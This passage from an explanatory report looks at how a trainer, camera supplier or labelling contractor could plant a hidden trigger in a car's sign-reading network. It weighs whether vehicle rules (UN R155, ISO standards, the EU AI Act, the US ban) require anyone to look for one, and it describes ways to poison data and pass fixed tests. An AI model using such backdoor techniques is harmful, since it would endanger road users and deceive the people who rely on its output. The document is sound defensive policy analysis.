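| Finished camera system | Everything, including the architecture | Often only the camera's output |
| Labelling contractor | The labels | The images, the labels and her own training |

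### The cloud services of 2017

Gu and colleagues name three commercial services to show that outsourced training was common. Amazon offered a ready-made virtual machine with deep learning software, which customers could run on its rented computers. Google let customers upload a model and training data, then trained the model in its cloud. Microsoft had a similar service.

Amazon's customers ran the training themselves. Google's service was closer to outsourcing, but the customer still supplied the model to be trained. Under the 2017 threat model, the trainer has much more freedom and can add images, change any setting or write the weights by hand.

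The paper cites the price of rented machines as evidence that training services were popular. Two days before the 2017 deadline of a large machine-learning conference, an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached $144 an hour, the maximum possible price. Many researchers evidently wanted to rent machines, but they may have run the training themselves.

A cloud company could still interfere with training because it controls the hardware. But it would have to alter a program that a customer wrote, and the customer could repeat part of the training run elsewhere and compare the weights. A rogue employee or an intruder seems a more likely culprit than the company.

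### The camera supplier and the labelling contractor

A supplier of finished cameras has more ways to hide a backdoor than the trainer that Gu and colleagues described in 2017, who had to hide it in an architecture the user had specified. A carmaker that buys a complete camera specifies what the camera must do, not how many layers its network has. The supplier could therefore add a separate network to detect the trigger, which Gu and colleagues used only as an illustration, or put the backdoor in ordinary program code.

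The carmaker is also less able to check for a backdoor. Weight analysis, most trigger inversion, pruning and retraining all require access to the network, which a supplier may refuse to provide to protect its trade secrets. Without that access, the carmaker can only show signs to the camera and check the output, which is much like the validation test a backdoor is designed to pass.

A labelling contractor has the least control. The contractor labels images that the user keeps, so he can't normally paste a yellow square onto a sign. He could mislabel signs that already have a suitable mark, but the photographs might contain very few such signs. Older research on poisoning considers a similar attacker, who Gu and colleagues say is assumed to influence only a fixed share of the training data.

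The 2017 team marked every stop sign, so it is unclear how small that share can be for road signs. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which altering 0.01 percent of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor. But that experiment used a different kind of model, and 0.01 percent of a set of 8,612 photographs is less than one image.

False labels are also easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, since anyone can see that a photograph labelled "speed limit" shows a stop sign. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is false and the user rechecks $k$ of them at random, she finds at least one false label with probability

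$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k.$$

A reviewer who rechecks 500 randomly chosen labels has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one false label if one in 100 is false, and a 39 percent chance if one in 1,000 is. She may still take a mislabelled stop sign for an honest mistake, since labellers make those too. To recognise an attack, she would have to notice that the wrong labels belong to signs with the same mark.

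### How carmakers get their sign readers

Carmakers seldom disclose who trained the network in a particular car model, so there is no good public count of how many use each arrangement. But individual cases are well known. The 2016 Teslas that McAfee fooled with tape used a camera system from Mobileye, which sells carmakers its own chips and vision software together. Tesla has since switched to training its own networks. Outside labelling is also an established business. Scale AI, for example, grew in its early years by labelling images for companies developing self-driving cars.

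The pure training service, in which the carmaker designs the network and someone else only trains it, is probably the least common arrangement. A company that can design a sign detector can usually train it too, on its own computers or rented ones. The first premise of the 2017 scenario is therefore doubtful if taken literally, but the danger doesn't depend on it, since a carmaker that buys a finished camera trusts an outsider with even more than the training.

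There appears to be no publicly documented case of a backdoored network in a vehicle on sale. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists data poisoning among eight types of attack on vehicle vision, but the attacks on sign readers it describes are researchers' experiments with light, shadow and reflective patches. It mentions crashes involving a Tesla in Florida and an Uber test car in Arizona as examples of perception that wasn't robust enough, rather than sabotage.

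The known attacks through public model repositories relied on hostile code, not on a backdoor trained into the model. Safer file formats can stop a model file from running code, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that they don't address malicious behaviour in the model itself. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety. A camera supplier that sells to many carmakers would risk its whole business by planting a backdoor, but an employee with access to the training data might have less to lose.

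### What a carmaker must show under UN rules

Cars need cybersecurity approval in the EU and in other countries that apply *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), usually called R155. The regulation comes from UNECE, the UN commission under which governments agree on common vehicle rules. A 2022 amendment, cited in *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026), added R155 to the EU's own approval law.

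An authority first certifies the carmaker's cybersecurity management system, its processes for finding and treating risks, for up to three years. To get this certificate, the carmaker must show how it manages its dependence on suppliers and service providers. The authority then approves each type of vehicle, and the carmaker must identify and manage the risks that suppliers and service providers bring to that type. The authority verifies both by checking documents.

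The authority also tests a vehicle, but only to confirm that the carmaker has put its documented security measures in place. It tests a sample of these measures, concentrating on the risks that the risk assessment rates as high. If the carmaker never thought of a hidden trigger, its documents contain no measure against one for the authority to test.

R155 doesn't mention neural networks or training data, but an annex lists threats that every carmaker must consider, including "hardware or software, engineered to enable an attack". A backdoored sign reader fits that description well. The listed countermeasure is to follow cybersecurity best practices for developing hardware and software. The next item on the list is ordinary software bugs, for which the annex adds testing "with adequate coverage". It doesn't list testing as a countermeasure for deliberately compromised parts.

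Updates have a similar gap. The annex calls for secure update procedures to address the risk that someone corrupts software before the update process begins. Like a signature, these procedures protect a file on its way to the car, but they don't help if the trainer has already planted a backdoor in it.

The carmaker must also assess any relevant risk that isn't on the list, and if a listed countermeasure is not enough, it must find another. The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker hasn't done enough testing to verify that its security measures work. An assessor who knew about the 2017 experiment could therefore ask what the carmaker had done to check the weights, and could refuse approval if the answer was poor. But R155 doesn't require an assessor to demand a search for a trigger, and if the assessor had never heard of backdoored networks, the carmaker could probably satisfy them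 by documenting its supplier.

Only the carmaker answers to the approval authority. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval body, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that suppliers can't obtain R155 approval, and that the carmaker must pass security requirements down to any supplier that could introduce a risk. The trainer is therefore bound mainly by contract. *Connected and Exposed* (2025), which compares several sets of vehicle security rules, notes that R155 requires carmakers to involve suppliers but provides no way to enforce data sharing. Suppliers are supposed to give the authority the information it needs for its checks, even if that includes trade secrets. If they don't, the authority can refuse approval, but that mainly punishes the carmaker.

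R155 could be more useful after a crash, because it requires carmakers to log data that helps to detect attacks and analyse them afterwards. If the log includes the camera image, investigators can run it through the network again and look for the mark on the sign, but if it contains only the label, they learn that the car read "80" without learning why. The regulation doesn't specify whether the car must store the image or just the label.

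### Two standards for engineers

R155 sets out what a carmaker must achieve. For the engineering, carmakers can use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard. A footnote in R155 mentions it as an example of what assessors should know. Under the standard, the customer evaluates a supplier's ability to do secure work, and the two agree in writing on who is responsible for which tasks. It also sets out a threat analysis, in which engineers list what an attacker might do and rate the likelihood and harm of each attack.

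A written agreement of this kind would be the natural place to require access to the weights, a record of the training data or an independent scan, but the parties have to think of these requirements themselves. *Connected and Exposed* points out that the standard leads carmakers to expect audits of their suppliers, but nobody has the authority to enforce them. An audit could also miss a backdoor if the auditor examined how the supplier manages passwords and software changes but not the neural network itself.

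ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. It addresses unsafe behaviour caused by an AI component's inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults, and it covers how engineers collect and check training data. This is closer to the problem, because a data check might turn up marked stop signs with false labels. But it is a safety document and deals mostly with accidental failures. A dishonest trainer who does the data check himself can show the user clean data and train on something else.

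A backdoored sign reader concerns both safety engineers, who look for what could go wrong, and security engineers, who look for what someone could do on purpose, so each group might leave it to the other. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) proposes combining the two analyses for the networks that interpret a car's surroundings, with one shared description of the system and a joint comparison of the resulting goals. For a stop sign, the safety analysis would show that misreading it as a speed limit could send the car into a junction, and in the threat analysis engineers would look for anyone who could cause that misreading. Together, the analyses might lead the team to consider the trainer. They wouldn't show how to find a hidden trigger, but they could justify paying for a search.

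### The poisoning clause in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most explicit of these rules. Article 15 requires cybersecurity measures for high-risk AI systems. As quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), these must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that manipulate the training data or the pre-trained components used in training. The Act calls the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning.

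This is the only rule here that comes close to requiring a search, because it uses the word "detect". *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which derives a list of risks from the Act's requirements, puts both kinds of poisoning under Article 15 and inaccurate labels under Article 10. A company subject to these articles would therefore have to consider its labelling contractor as well as its trainer.

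A downloaded detector of American signs, retrained for Sweden, is clearly a pre-trained component. It is less clear that the term covers a complete network from a training service, although the article also mentions "model flaws", which could cover it. The article also requires the system to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit its weaknesses. That phrase covers a person who later puts a sticker on a stop sign. It is less clear whether it covers the dishonest trainer, because the user authorised him to do the training.

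Article 15 mostly doesn't apply directly to cars, however, because Article 2(2) exempts products under certain older EU laws, including type-approved vehicles, from most of the Act's high-risk duties. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Until it does, a carmaker whose sign reader contains a trigger has probably not violated Article 15, even though the article describes the problem well.

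### The new regulation on automated driving

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Governments voted for a UN regulation on such vehicles in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation, numbered 185 in draft, will take effect after that period, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

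The UN regulation on automated driving systems covers only systems that can perform the whole driving task under defined conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A sign reader that only supports speed assistance is therefore outside its scope. The manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. It does this through a safety case, a structured set of claims and arguments backed by evidence, which the authority reviews.

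According to meeting reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told governments that the rules rely more on this safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A reviewer could object to a safety case that never considers a dishonest trainer. Authorities will also check whether the manufacturer's test scenarios include reasonably foreseeable conditions. A manufacturer can foresee stickers on stop signs but not the particular trigger.

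In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" that would cover training data, model development, testing and monitoring, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. This would fill a gap in R155, which never mentions training data. But the proposal is also meant to avoid test procedures for particular AI products and new approvals each time a model changes. A backdoored network that arrived in an update would then reach the road with no outside check unless the carmaker did one.

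Another October paper, from the UK and its approval agency, considers whether the supplier of an automated driving system could get its own approval, as makers of tyres and lamps can. The supplier would then answer directly to an authority, which could examine the system once instead of for every vehicle that uses it. This would help with backdoors, since the authority would deal with the supplier, which has the weights. The UK also lists drawbacks, including unclear legal responsibility and the risk that the companies would withhold information.

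Japan has raised the concern that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident when a single network does everything from interpreting the camera image to deciding how to drive. Such a car might not produce a separate "stop" or "speed limit" label to check, so a misread sign would be harder to distinguish from a bad driving decision.

### The American ban by country

In the United States, by contrast, a Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bans certain connected-vehicle software from companies with a sufficient link to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The rule covers software for the car's external communications and for automated driving systems that can perform the whole driving task. Most sign readers in today's cars only assist a driver, so the ban would not cover them as automated driving software.

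Where the ban applies, it goes further than a documentation requirement, because a carmaker can't satisfy it with a well-written file. It may well reduce the risk that a hostile government puts pressure on a supplier, which is its main purpose. But it depends on where the supplier comes from rather than on what the network does, so it would exclude a trainer in China even if that trainer were honest. It wouldn't stop a dishonest trainer in Ohio from supplying a backdoored network, because it doesn't require anyone to look for a trigger.

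American safety regulators don't require a search either. The UN's automated driving rules bind the United States only if it chooses to adopt them. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will accept comments until July 2027. It lists 15 possible chapters, including ones on safety cases and work zones but none specifically on cybersecurity or suppliers.

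### Should the rules require a test?

A good argument for rules about process is that a backdoor is easiest to prevent before the network reaches the car. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, argues that compromised components become much harder to detect once an operator has built them into a larger system. It therefore stresses records of origin and audits before deployment. Under that approach, a carmaker would find out who labelled the images, who ran the training and what went into it before accepting the network.

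A dishonest trainer could also get around a mandatory trigger test. The authority would have to describe the test well enough for carmakers to prepare, and the trainer could then adjust his network until it passed. Uneven results across TrojAI rounds suggest that a fixed test would become outdated anyway. A process rule can instead require the carmaker to use the best current methods. It also creates a record of who did what, which may deter a trainer who would otherwise expect to stay anonymous.

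Most of this evidence comes from the people under suspicion. A dishonest trainer can complete every form correctly, keep good records of the clean data and still deliver a backdoored network. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* argues that conventional supply-chain defences are insufficient against attacks on data and models, partly because AI systems are non-deterministic. An inspector can sometimes rebuild ordinary software from its source code and check that the two versions match. But two honest training runs on the same data can produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated. A model may also derive from several others, each with its own history to check.

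A requirement to follow "best practices" is weak because a carmaker can truthfully report that it followed every established practice even if nobody looked at the sign reader's weights. Software developers have had decades to agree on how to review code, but there is no comparable agreement on how to examine a sign reader for triggers.

The case against process rules is therefore strong if the rules require only paperwork, but they can require more. An authority could use R155 as it stands to ask for an independent scan of the network, a training record checked by someone other than the trainer, or a second sign reader from another supplier. None of these would guarantee that the network is clean, and the authority would need staff who can judge the results. A carmaker with a sealed camera would first have to persuade its supplier to let an outside laboratory see the weights. The carmaker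 would have the most leverage before signing the contract, while the supplier still wants the order.
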